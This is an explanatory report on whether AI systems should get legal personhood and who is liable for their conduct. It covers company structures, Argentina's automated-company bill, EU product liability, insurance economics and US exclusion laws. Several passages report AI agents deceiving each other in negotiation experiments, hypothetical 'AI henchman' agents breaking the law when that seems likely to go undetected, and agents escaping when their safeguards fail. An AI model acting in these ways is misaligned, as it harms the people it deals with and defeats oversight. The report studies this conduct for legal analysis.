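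The right to own property gives a court something to seize, and the right to make contracts lets other people deal with the entity directly. The duty of mandate adherence presumably confines a chartered entity to the purpose in its charter. Perpetuity is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Companies already have it in the sense that they can outlive their founders, but an unconditional right to exist would prevent a court from dissolving the entity.

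Leibo and colleagues would grant this status where it is useful. They refuse to list properties that would make an AI system a person, and would have each community decide whether a particular bundle of rights and responsibilities solves a problem. Autonomy creates the problem, and impact makes it more urgent. Leibo and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that direct financial transactions, regulate an important supply chain or verify identities. If such an agent failed and the authorities could find nobody to deal with, the result might resemble the collapse of a bank that was "too big to fail".

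Even in that example, impact alone would not justify legal status. If a payment system of the same size had a known and solvent owner, the case would be much weaker, because the authorities could give their orders to the owner. The case would be stronger for an ownerless agent that had caused a modest loss than for that owned system.

Usefulness is also a difficult test, because a legal status can help some people at the expense of others. A company that sells AI agents would benefit from a rule that made each agent liable for its own mistakes only up to a small sum, but the agents' victims would not. Leibo and colleagues accept that power will influence the outcome. They say their approach offers a clearer way to compare the benefits and drawbacks of proposals but does not resolve the power struggle.

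Their approach could also justify protections that have little to do with paying damages. They imagine a family that has for decades consulted an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. The family might want the law to forbid deleting the system, whether or not it could feel anything. This is close to Wojtczak's argument from social roles, except that the law would protect the system because doing so helps settle a conflict between people.

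### A company around the AI system

An AI system could operate through a company, so a legislature might not need to create a new kind of legal person. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law already allowed this in theory, since the rules for forming a limited liability company do not explicitly require a human being. Lynn LoPucki, another American legal scholar, replied in 2017 that such "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and conduct illegal business, and would undermine democratic control. He wanted the law to prevent algorithms from setting up companies without adequate human oversight.

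Brensing tries to answer LoPucki with a two-company structure. The AI system works through an operating company, which can own assets, make contracts and appear in court, but may act only for a stated purpose. A holding company under human control owns the operating company and is ultimately liable. For example, if the AI system rented a warehouse and failed to pay, the landlord would sue the operating company first and could presumably pursue the holding company for the rest.

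A similar proposal by Okuno and Okuno (2025) would put an AI model under a master company and create a legally separate unit for each use, with its own assets and liabilities. It aims to contain the liability from each use within existing commercial law. Brensing designed his structure for future systems that come close to acting independently, and wants people to be able to reverse it if it goes wrong.

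Brensing bases his proposal on the autonomy of AI systems and on uncertainty about what autonomous systems might do or be. He appeals to the precautionary principle, which permits preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm before the science is settled. He applies it both to the damage that AI systems could cause and to the possibility that they are conscious. In his view, the principle requires societies to develop options between complete control and complete exclusion, but it does not oblige anyone to recognise artificial persons.

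Precaution can also count against the proposal. A bank account and the power to make contracts let an AI system do things it otherwise could not, and LoPucki's worries about crime and democratic control also concern potentially serious harm. The principle gives no way to tell which of these risks is greater.

Brensing's structure is also in tension with his argument that human responsibility becomes merely formal once a system is sufficiently autonomous, because humans still control the holding company and bear the ultimate liability. If their control is real, the law could hold them responsible without the operating company. Otherwise, the holding company is the kind of formal sponsor he considers inadequate.

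The structure could still have practical benefits. Separate accounts would make it easier to see what the AI system had earned, spent and promised, and a limited purpose would give a court a clear reason to intervene if the system acted outside it. Brensing, who is affiliated with the AGI Rights Project, says that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development. A pilot could show whether company registries and courts will accept the structure, but it would show little about how the structure performs after a large loss unless one occurs.

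Brensing contrasts his proposal with a more cautious one by Baeyaert (2025), who would give AI systems legal recognition only in particular contexts within high-risk domains and leave ultimate responsibility with humans. Brensing agrees that recognition need not depend on consciousness, but thinks Baeyaert's model lacks a permanent institution to enforce human oversight.

Baeyaert's trigger is the closest of these to impact, since a domain is high-risk because mistakes in it can do serious harm. It is also practical, because legislators can list domains in advance, much as the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, without measuring what each system has done. But it is less precise than measuring impact, since it might include a hospital program that made little difference to anyone's treatment and would exclude a system with great influence in an unlisted field.

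Recognition would also be less necessary under Baeyaert's model than for an ownerless agent. If a human always has ultimate responsibility, there is already someone to sue, so some other benefit would have to justify the AI system's status.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. Under existing law, El Cronista explains, a company must have persons behind it, either humans or legal persons represented by humans. The bill would permit automated companies. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, these companies would do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents without needing employees, and would have to include the word "Automated" in their names.

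According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the bill's original text allowed AI agents to replace humans on the board of directors. The bill would also create a separate legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly on programmed rules and shared digital ledgers.

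Under the bill, the company would hold the rights, obligations and assets, and the AI system would do the work and perhaps make the decisions. Using an AI model this way would not make it a legal person, and iProfesional gives ChatGPT as an example. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, described the automated company to senators as a subtype of corporation run by software or robots, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*.

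Under this arrangement, the company can stay the same while its software changes. If an automated company replaced its AI model with one from another supplier, it would keep its debts and contracts. A customer would not need to know which model, or how many copies of it, had made a particular decision.

Under the bill, a company gains this status because its founders choose to set it up to run in this way. An automated company with no customers would have the same status as one that dominated a market, so the bill does not support the idea that impact earns recognition. It also does not require any test of how autonomous the software is. But the bill is far more permissive than the laws of some American states, which bar AI systems from being legal persons.

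Milei defended the plan in a newspaper article headlined "Argentina invites AI to free itself". According to Noqta, he argued that AI businesses deserve the same legal framework that has supported capitalism for centuries. The best version of this argument is that a company gives everyone who deals with an AI system a stable party to contract with and a separate pool of assets to claim against. Without a company, the same activity might continue through informal arrangements that are harder to tax or sue over.

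Besides the legal structure, Milei's plan includes low corporate taxes and a commitment to keep AI development unregulated. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly supported it, while critics called it a system of "programmed impunity".

The best reply to Milei's comparison is that it leaves out the duties company law places on directors. A company has limited liability and a separate legal personality, but its directors owe duties of care and loyalty and can be personally liable for breaking them. *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, an iProfesional article on the reform, makes this point with the example of an AI-run company that wrongly refuses someone credit or discriminates against a job applicant. The victim needs to know whom to claim against, and an explanation of the algorithm doesn't meet that need.

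The victim could claim against the company, so the reply is strongest when the company has no money or when the aim is to make somebody take care to prevent harm. If software holds every seat on the board, directors' duties cannot influence anyone's conduct.

The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reported in July that the bill made human shareholders optional but still required a human to answer for the company's debts. If so, the proposal was less radical than its publicity suggested. It was still controversial in the Senate, where Sturzenegger had defended it before a committee in June. According to Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026), the objections there concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

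The government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August, after the bill had stalled (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, the committee heard specialists who disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

The most important change also came in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that they wanted to amend the bill to define responsibility more clearly and require automated companies to have responsible human beings. According to iProfesional, this was meant to ensure that people dealing with an AI-run company could always identify someone who answered for it.

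The amendment would bring the Argentine plan closer to Brensing's structure, in which a company contains the AI system and people remain responsible for the company. It would not by itself guarantee compensation, because the responsible person might have less money than the company owed. Requiring capital or insurance, as with the digital peculium, would address that problem more directly.

A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also permit automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes "human responsibility", and its rules for identifying a company's real owners would help with the shell companies that worry Leibo and colleagues.

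The government's company bill was still under discussion in October 2026, and its text could change. At a long sitting in late November, the Senate voted on electoral reform, gambling and a register of parents who owe child maintenance, among other matters, according to Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026). Even if the Senate approved the company bill, the Chamber of Deputies would also have to pass it before it became law.

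## The case for legal consequences without personhood

The Argentine senators who want a responsible human behind every automated company are defending a principle that most liability law already follows. An AI system's behaviour can have serious legal consequences while the system remains an object. People who hold this view can accept the first premise of the argument from impact, that a system makes a large difference, but reject the second. A large impact may justify a lawsuit or a new regulation, but the defendant should be a company or a person.

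*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford University's Center for Legal Informatics, sets out a detailed version of this position. Gervais and Nay call AI systems phantom agents because they negotiate, advise and pursue goals in ways that affect people's rights, yet the law does not hold them responsible for anything. They would leave the systems without legal responsibility and attribute their conduct to the people and companies behind them.

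### Attribution without status

Many legal rules depend on intent. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Suppose a trading system develops a deceptive strategy that nobody asked for. A court might find that the system has no mind and that no human intended the deception, in which case nobody committed fraud.

Gervais and Nay reply that courts have never had direct access to anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man claimed that his written agreement to sell his farm had been a joke. The court enforced it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious intention. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing their employees' knowledge to them. American statutes on electronic transactions let software conclude a contract that no human has reviewed, and the intent comes from the decision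 to use the software for that purpose.

Gervais and Nay therefore separate the legal questions about an AI system into three layers:

- **Status** concerns whether the system is a legal person with rights of its own.
- **Attribution** concerns who is legally responsible for the system's behaviour, and whether that behaviour counts as intentional.
- **Governance** concerns how the law manages risk and compensates victims, through regulation, liability rules and insurance.

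A court can decide who is responsible for an AI system's actions without deciding the system's legal status. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for misleading a customer, without needing a theory of what the chatbot was.

On this approach, an AI system's autonomy is a reason to hold its operator responsible rather than an excuse. A firm that tells its software to "negotiate the best available terms" has delegated a decision, and agency law generally makes people bear the risk of the discretion they delegate. California has partly adopted this approach by statute. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, a law signed in October 2025 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim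 by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a victim may still lose.

Gervais and Nay argue that attribution does not give an AI system legal status under another name, because the system gains no power to sue, own property or make contracts for itself, and responsibility stays with its principal. When an American appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the platform's own expressive conduct, it attributed them to the company and not to the algorithm.

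They also argue that attribution can vary between areas of law, whereas personhood brings all its consequences at once unless a statute limits them. This is less convincing, because Kurki's bundle theory and the "punctual" status that Księżak and Wojtczak propose would both let a legislature grant the incidents of personhood one at a time. The more important difference between attribution and personhood is who has to pay.

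### Five factors for treating conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay propose that courts use five factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

| Factor | What a court would ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did the system go beyond its instructions? | The wider the gap, the less the conduct resembles a mechanical extension of an instruction |
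| Goal persistence | Did it adapt to obstacles and keep pursuing the same objective? | Courts already infer purpose from this pattern in people |
| Inducement of reliance | Did its design lead people to trust it or become attached to it? | The designers could expect the reliance that followed |
| Opacity | Can anyone explain or reconstruct what it did? | Demanding proof of a specific human intention could leave nobody accountable |
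| Deployment context | Did it work in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people? | The danger justifies a lower threshold |

An AI system's conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, where Gervais and Nay would punish people for recklessly deploying dangerous systems but never the systems themselves. Because the factors have no weights, two judges could easily agree on every factor and still reach different results. No court has adopted the factors as a test.

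Gervais and Nay ran two experiments relevant to the first two factors. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with login controls despite repeated failures in its environment, such as missing software and a corrupted configuration. In fifty trials, the agents never drifted from the goal, and some switched programming languages to get around an obstacle. In the other, agents negotiated with each other under broad instructions. They came up with terms that nobody had specified and sometimes used deception to get a better deal.

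Recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk. Published evidence that AI agents deceive each other in negotiations will make it harder for companies that deploy such agents to deny that awareness. But these results are preliminary. The trials counted an agent as faithful to its goal even if it gave up, and an AI coding tool, Claude Code, built, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human direction. A court would need independent replication before relying on the results.

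The factors on reliance and context have more support from litigation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company whose chatbot he had become attached to. They alleged that the chatbot's design encouraged emotional dependence and that it lacked adequate safeguards. In 2025, a federal court in Florida dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations were true. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

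The five factors do not include the size of a system's impact. A chatbot that harmed a single teenager could satisfy all five, while a simple program that set prices for millions of people might satisfy none. Impact matters at the other two stages of a case, because a victim must have suffered harm to sue for damages, and the scale of possible harm affects how much regulation or insurance is appropriate.

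### Duties addressed to the AI system

Gervais and Nay never place a duty on the AI system itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose doing so in *Law-Following AI*, by treating AI agents as legal actors. Their main concern is the "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that helps the principal and seems likely to go undetected. They want the law to require agents that refuse to break it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* make clear that such an agent would refuse to use illegal means even to carry out a lawful order.

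O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a knife to answer the obvious objection that an AI agent is only a tool. They agree that people should blame the stabber and not the knife. But they think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and if it could detect that someone was about to use it for murder.

Even if an AI agent's developer and user remain liable, as O'Keefe and colleagues intend, one reason to place a duty on the agent is that it would give courts a standard for judging whether the agent acted wrongfully. Courts would need such a standard to apply the rule of employer liability to AI agents, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. Gervais and Nay rely on the same rule, so their approach also needs a standard for the agent's conduct.

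O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that lawsuits after the event are enough. Illegal conduct by a sophisticated agent may be hard to detect, and the cause of the harm may be hard to prove. A company may have arranged its finances so that it has little money to lose. Governments and officials also have legal immunities, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about a state that replaces its civil servants with agents willing to carry out unlawful orders.

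They would therefore regulate design. In high-stakes government work, an agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before being deployed. They are less sure about private companies, for which they consider weaker rules, such as a requirement to disclose which laws an agent follows and how reliably. They also leave open which laws should bind the agents and how strictly. The potential impact of a deployment would thus determine how demanding the rules were, without giving the agent any rights.

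Duties that depend on a mental state are a further difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could infer what an agent knew from the information it received, or from the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, although this reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Lawmakers could instead leave the mental element out of offences for AI agents. An agent would then break the rule against deceptive business practices by making a false statement to obtain someone's property, regardless of what it "believed".

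In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) doubts that an AI system can take responsibility, since nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would affect it as punishment affects a person. This is a serious problem for proposals that rely on suing or fining AI systems, but less of a problem for O'Keefe and colleagues, who rely on design requirements and sanctions against people. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, which is critical of parts of their proposal, identifies a precedent for legal actors without personhood in Spanish law's category of entities without legal personality.

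### Liability in the European Union

A court that holds "the people behind the system" responsible must still choose among them. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility by what each party controls, so that a developer answers for training and a deploying company for safeguards. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts cases by how the person and the system interacted. If the person used the system only as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply. If they planned together, Yao draws on the law on people who act in concert. The hardest category is "autonomous drift", in which the user did not choose the harmful course and the developer could not specifically foresee it.

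Strict liability makes some of these cases easier because the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December.

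If a household robot knocks someone over after a software update, the injured person has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the defect came from the manufacturer's own update. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the robot was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that the same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

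Victims may still have trouble getting compensation when an AI system behaves unpredictably. The directive keeps a "development risks" defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), countries can depart from this defence only under tight conditions. A developer might use the defence in exactly the cases of drift where strict liability seems most useful.

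The directive also covers only some kinds of impact. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that only natural persons can claim, so a company that loses money has to use other law. The damage covered includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally, which are mostly effects on people's bodies and surroundings. A hiring program that wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants would have a large impact on decisions, but the applicants would usually have no claim under the directive, though they might under discrimination law.

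A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered fault-based claims and might have helped some of those applicants. In certain cases involving AI, it would have let courts presume a causal link unless the defendant proved otherwise. According to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Claims outside product liability now depend largely on national law.

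Product liability also depends on each country passing its own legislation. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, while ten other member states had published drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft in early December. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability, but it does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

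The European Union has changed who pays and what the victim has to prove, which deals with part of the problem its Parliament raised in 2017. None of these measures gives an AI system any legal status.

### The liability shield

The main practical argument against granting AI systems personhood is that companies could use it to avoid paying for harm. Brakel describes a firm that sets up an AI entity, has it take risks the firm would not take itself, and lets it fail when something goes wrong. Gervais and Nay similarly warn that personhood could move blame away from people who still have meaningful control.

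An invented example shows how this would affect safety. An operator's AI system has a 2% chance of causing a €2 million loss in a given year, so the expected loss is €40,000. A precaution costing €10,000 would halve that chance and reduce the expected loss by €20,000, so it is worth taking.

Now suppose that the AI system is a separate legal person with €100,000, and that its victims cannot claim anything more from the operator.

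| | Operator fully liable | Liability capped at €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | €40,000 | €2,000 |
| Expected payment with the precaution | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| Value of the precaution to the operator | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Does the operator take it? | Yes | No |

With the cap, an operator who cares only about money will not spend €10,000 to save €1,000. The loss remains twice as likely as it should be, and if it happens, the victims bear €1.9 million of it. The cap also encourages operators to run systems that cost society more than they are worth. Even with the precaution, this system costs society an average of €30,000 a year, but the operator would deploy it for any benefit above €2,000.

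The problem is the cap, not legal status as such. A legislature could make the AI system a legal person and keep the operator fully liable, in which case the figures in the first column would apply. Refusing personhood does not remove the problem either, because a firm can put the same system into an ordinary subsidiary with €100,000, or the operator may be a small company with no other assets. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out that the revised directive has no financial ceiling on damages, but unlimited liability does not help a victim whose defendant has no money.

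One solution is a minimum capital requirement. The precaution reduces the chance of a loss by one percentage point, so it is worth €10,000 to the operator only if the operator stands to lose at least €1 million. A requirement above €1 million would restore the incentive to take care, but full compensation would require €2 million. Either sum might exclude small firms whose systems are safe, and the requirement would achieve little if the owner could withdraw the money before a claim arrived.

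Compulsory insurance, which Gervais and Nay also suggest, would tie up less money. If an insurer covers the whole €2 million and charges according to risk, the premium is about €40,000 without the precaution and €20,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The operator saves €20,000 by spending €10,000 on the precaution, as under full liability, and victims receive full compensation.

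This works only if the insurer can tell whether the operator has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the precaution saves the operator nothing, so the incentive is even weaker than under the cap. Low limits on cover would also leave the incentive too weak. With cover of €500,000 and no liability beyond it, the precaution would reduce the premium by only €5,000.

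An insurer might also be unable to estimate the risk. If it insured 100 systems with the precaution and 100 without, it would expect one loss in the first group and two in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Developers may replace the underlying model before the insurer has collected more data. Many operators may also suffer losses at once. If 500 operators used the same model and one fault caused a €2 million loss at each of them, insurers would owe €1 billion after collecting perhaps €20 million in premiums. Pooled compensation funds or a state guarantee might cover such an event, but they would need their own way of charging riskier operators more.

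### Systems without a reachable principal

Full liability requires somebody to hold liable, and insurance requires somebody to buy the policy. Gervais and Nay think that AI systems are easier than animals in this respect, because an AI system's behaviour traces back to the design choices of an identifiable human principal. They say that this is and must be the case. The strongest reply is that it may stop being true, as with the ownerless and hidden agents that Leibo and colleagues describe. Somebody must have built such an agent, but the developer may have released it free of charge years earlier, and the revised directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

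The directive is meant to ensure that a victim can always find a defendant. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* describes a chain of liability that runs from the manufacturer to importers, authorised representatives and the companies that store and ship products. Distributors and some online platforms can also be liable, typically if they fail to name a responsible business within a month. This should work well for a robot sold in a shop. It would work much less well for an agent that runs on rented servers and sells its own services, because it may have no importer or distributor.

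Even then, some remedies do not require personhood. A pooled fund could pay victims without a defendant, and a court could order the company that rents out the servers to switch the agent off. Designing agents to obey the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, may also help, because such an agent could continue to obey it after its owner died. This design would be less reliable for an agent that had escaped because its safeguards failed. For agents that do not follow the law, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical measures to block their access to large-scale computing infrastructure.

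Legal status becomes more useful if the agent has assets. Suppose an ownerless agent has earned €300,000 and then causes an equal loss. Its victims need a court that can take the money, and the court needs a rule about whom to proceed against. A claim against the assets themselves, as maritime law allows against ships, might be enough for a single accident. It would be less adequate if the agent had traded with the public for years, because its customers and suppliers would also need to know whether their contracts were binding and who had to perform them.

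## The case that what an entity is, not what it does, decides its status

Some writers think an AI agent's legal status should depend on the agent itself, however much or little it affects other people. The customers of an ownerless agent want to know whether their contracts bind anyone, but this is a reason to consider the customers' interests, not the agent's. One group of these writers would recognise certain AI systems for their own sake, because those systems might be able to suffer or might have the capacities of a person. The opposing group would reserve personhood for human beings and the organisations they form.

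### A realistic chance of sentience

The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* that if a being has at least a one in a thousand chance of being sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain), or of mattering morally for some other reason, people should consider its interests when they affect it. He starts from the common view that driving drunk is wrong even if a particular trip has only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and infers that a risk of that size always deserves some weight.

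A drunk driver endangers people who certainly matter, whereas deleting an AI system may harm no one. But anyone who multiplies the size of a harm by its probability has to treat the two cases alike, because doubt about whether there is a victim reduces the expected harm in the same way as doubt about whether an accident will happen.

Sebo then considers four possible bases for legal personhood: belonging to the human species, being covered by a social contract, belonging to a community, and having certain capacities. Each of the last three has a strict version, which would exclude some human beings, and a looser version, which would include them along with some nonhumans. He deliberately chooses sceptical numbers. The species view has a 1 in 4 chance of being correct, and each of the other six views has a 1 in 8 chance. Insects and future AI systems qualify only under the three looser views,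 with a 1 in 8 chance under each:

3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64, or about 4.7%

This is roughly one in twenty, far above one in a thousand. The figures are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. To bring the result below one in a thousand, a sceptic who accepted the other figures would have to lower the chance of qualifying under each looser view from 1 in 8 to less than 1 in 375.

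It is harder to justify granting personhood to an entity that has a one in twenty chance of deserving it. Sebo makes this easier by defining "person" in a way close to the Orthodox View, so a person in his sense might have only one weak protection. He also accepts that a middle category, such as "quasi-person", might serve the same purpose.

Insects show how little this argument depends on impact. About a quintillion are alive at any time. Some respond to painkillers as humans do, and some appear to weigh avoiding a harmful stimulus against other things they want, which suggests that they feel pain rather than merely react by reflex. Insects collectively keep ecosystems working, but a single ant makes almost no difference to anyone. An impact criterion might protect the ant population, in which one ant can replace another, but Sebo wants to protect the individual ant, whose claim to protection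 would be just as strong if it did nothing for the ecosystem.

One objection is that no legal system could cope with so many persons. Sebo replies that their rights could be few and weak, and that a judge could hear the claims of billions of chatbots together, as in a class action. If this is still too demanding, he thinks it shows that the world is tragic, not that these beings have no claim. That is a fair reply about whether they have a claim, but it gives a court little help in deciding how much protection a one-in-twenty chance deserves. Sebo acknowledges that his argument has few immediate practical implications.

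### Six criteria for natural personhood

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask which future AI systems might qualify as natural persons. A state creates a company and can dissolve it, but it only recognises a natural person, whose fundamental rights it cannot revoke. They suggest six criteria:

1. The ability to reason, which in the legal and philosophical sense includes taking responsibility for decisions.
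2. Autonomy.
3. An identity that persists over time.
4. Sentience or consciousness.
5. A robust inclination to follow appropriate moral principles.
6. The ability to make and keep promises.

Alexander and Simon leave open which of these are strictly necessary. They do not think that current language models qualify.

Impact is not on the list, and the closest criterion is autonomy. AI researchers may call a system an agent if it is intelligent, has lasting goals and has enough ways to change its environment. Alexander and Simon accept all three as parts of autonomy, but the legal and philosophical sense also requires a capacity for moral responsibility. The ability to change the environment is therefore only one part of one criterion. An agent could also have this ability without having had any impact, for example if it had never been used outside a laboratory.

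Alexander and Simon, unlike Sebo, doubt that sentience alone is enough for this kind of personhood, because welfare laws protect animals without making them persons. An ant would fail most of their criteria, since it cannot make a promise.

The fifth criterion is stricter than anything the law requires of human beings, since even a lifelong fraudster is still a natural person. Alexander and Simon want this criterion partly for safety, so that rights do not protect a system that nobody can bring into line with human values. That reason concerns what the system might do to people, so their test depends partly on consequences, even though it is mostly about the nature of the system.

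On Alexander and Simon's view, an AI system's potential impact can justify limiting its rights but does not explain why it has them. They argue that a government could switch off a dangerous AI person if it preserved the system's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its current state. They compare this to quarantine or pretrial detention, which restrict liberty without ending a life. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

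### Natural rights

Ehrett (2026) makes the second group's philosophical case in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. Ehrett argues that the founders of the United States believed that rights follow from the nature of their holder. On this view, human beings have a right to free speech because they are by nature free speakers. Because God created that nature, a government can violate the right but cannot abolish it. Ehrett concludes that an AI system has no such nature, so it has no natural rights for the law to recognise.

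Ehrett contrasts this with a modern view that a right is a policy choice about where the government may not act. If that view is correct, a legislature could choose to give a machine the same right.

A reader who does not share Ehrett's theology might still agree that a right should correspond to something in its holder, but it is hard to say what. If it is speech or reasoning, a machine might one day have it. If it is simply being human, the view faces Sebo's objection that a species is a biological category, and that nobody needs a genetic test to find out whether they have a right to life. Ehrett's religious premise answers this objection, but only for people who accept the premise.

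Companies are also a problem for his argument, because they have rights but no human nature. Ehrett regrets that American courts have given companies such broad free-speech rights. He worries that an AI developer could claim its system's output as its own protected speech, as Character.AI's lawyers tried to do. But the law gives a company the power to own a warehouse because that power is useful, not because it is a natural right. Natural-rights theory does not explain why the law could never give an AI system the same power.

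To exclude that possibility, Ehrett has to rely on the four consequences he expects. Developers would find it easier to avoid liability, as the previous section discussed. They would also gain political power by speaking for supposedly helpless systems. Relationships with machines would lose their remaining stigma, leaving people lonelier. Society would treat people with intellectual disabilities worse if it came to regard cognitive ability as the basis of personhood.

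The last of these is a serious objection to any proposal that rewards intelligence. It is less effective against Sebo, who rejects the strict capacity tests because they would exclude some human beings. On loneliness, Ehrett cites a survey in which 25% of young American adults thought AI could replace real romantic relationships. They held this view without any change in the law, and the survey cannot show whether legal personhood would make relationships with AI more common.

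### The exclusion laws

Some American states have turned the second group's conclusion into law. Idaho was first, and its governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, wanted to prevent campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and natural features, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’*. AI was not the main target, but she also warned colleagues about brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026).

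*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that legislators had introduced exclusion bills in 12 states by September 2026, and that four of the bills had become law. It describes all four as bans on AI personhood, but their texts differ considerably.

| State | Year enacted | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
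| North Dakota | 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI or ten other categories, including plants, land and weather |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |

North Dakota's original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI and even for corporations, but Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) announced a measure that would have excluded AI from the legal meanings of "life" and "natural person" as well as "person". Its Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". LegiList's *SB 837* shows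 that the Senate also narrowed this bill in April, keeping only the definition of "person", and that it became law later that month.

A definition is weaker than a prohibition because it controls only how courts read the word "person" in statutes. Tennessee could still pass a statute that names AI systems and gives them a particular right or duty.

The prohibition in Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) goes further, but it is unclear how far, because the same chapter of the Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. Utah could still impose a single duty on an AI agent, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, if the phrase means the full set of rights and obligations, but not if it means any one of them.

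The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued Utah in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The group argues that the legislature is dictating legal conclusions that judges should reach themselves as the common law develops. The case was still pending in mid-2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

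Corporations keep their status under these laws. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly protects companies and municipalities that the state already recognised. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, said it identifies personhood with "a human being, and that's it", although Utah's corporations are still legal persons. Liebman concludes that legislators use personhood to express political views about who should matter, and that the concept has no stable meaning.

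The sponsors could answer that companies are organisations of human beings. Most are, but AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws do not settle whether AI agents could run a company.

Pending bills would close this gap. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent AI systems from serving as company directors, owning property or marrying. It would also declare them "nonsentient" and void any attempt to hold them liable. Missouri's *HB 1746* is similar. Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but that bill was not among the four laws that AI Frontiers counted in September. Ohio's bill will lapse if legislators do not pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

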